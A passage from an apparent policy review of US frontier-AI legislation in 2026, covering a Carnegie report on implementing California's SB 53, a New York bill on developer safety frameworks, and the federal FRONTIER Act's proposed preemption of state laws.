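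*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, is more cautious. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and lists which companies to cover among the first choices California has to make. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Better evaluation would also help with equivalence, because a state can't apply a performance test without being able to test models. But evidence gathered under SB 53 will come mostly from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it will be weakest on the models that an equivalence clause would add.

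The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks but leave the definition of a frontier model unchanged.

Congress may take the choice away from the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. It is unclear whether a state could still regulate a model too small to be "frontier" under the federal definition. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.
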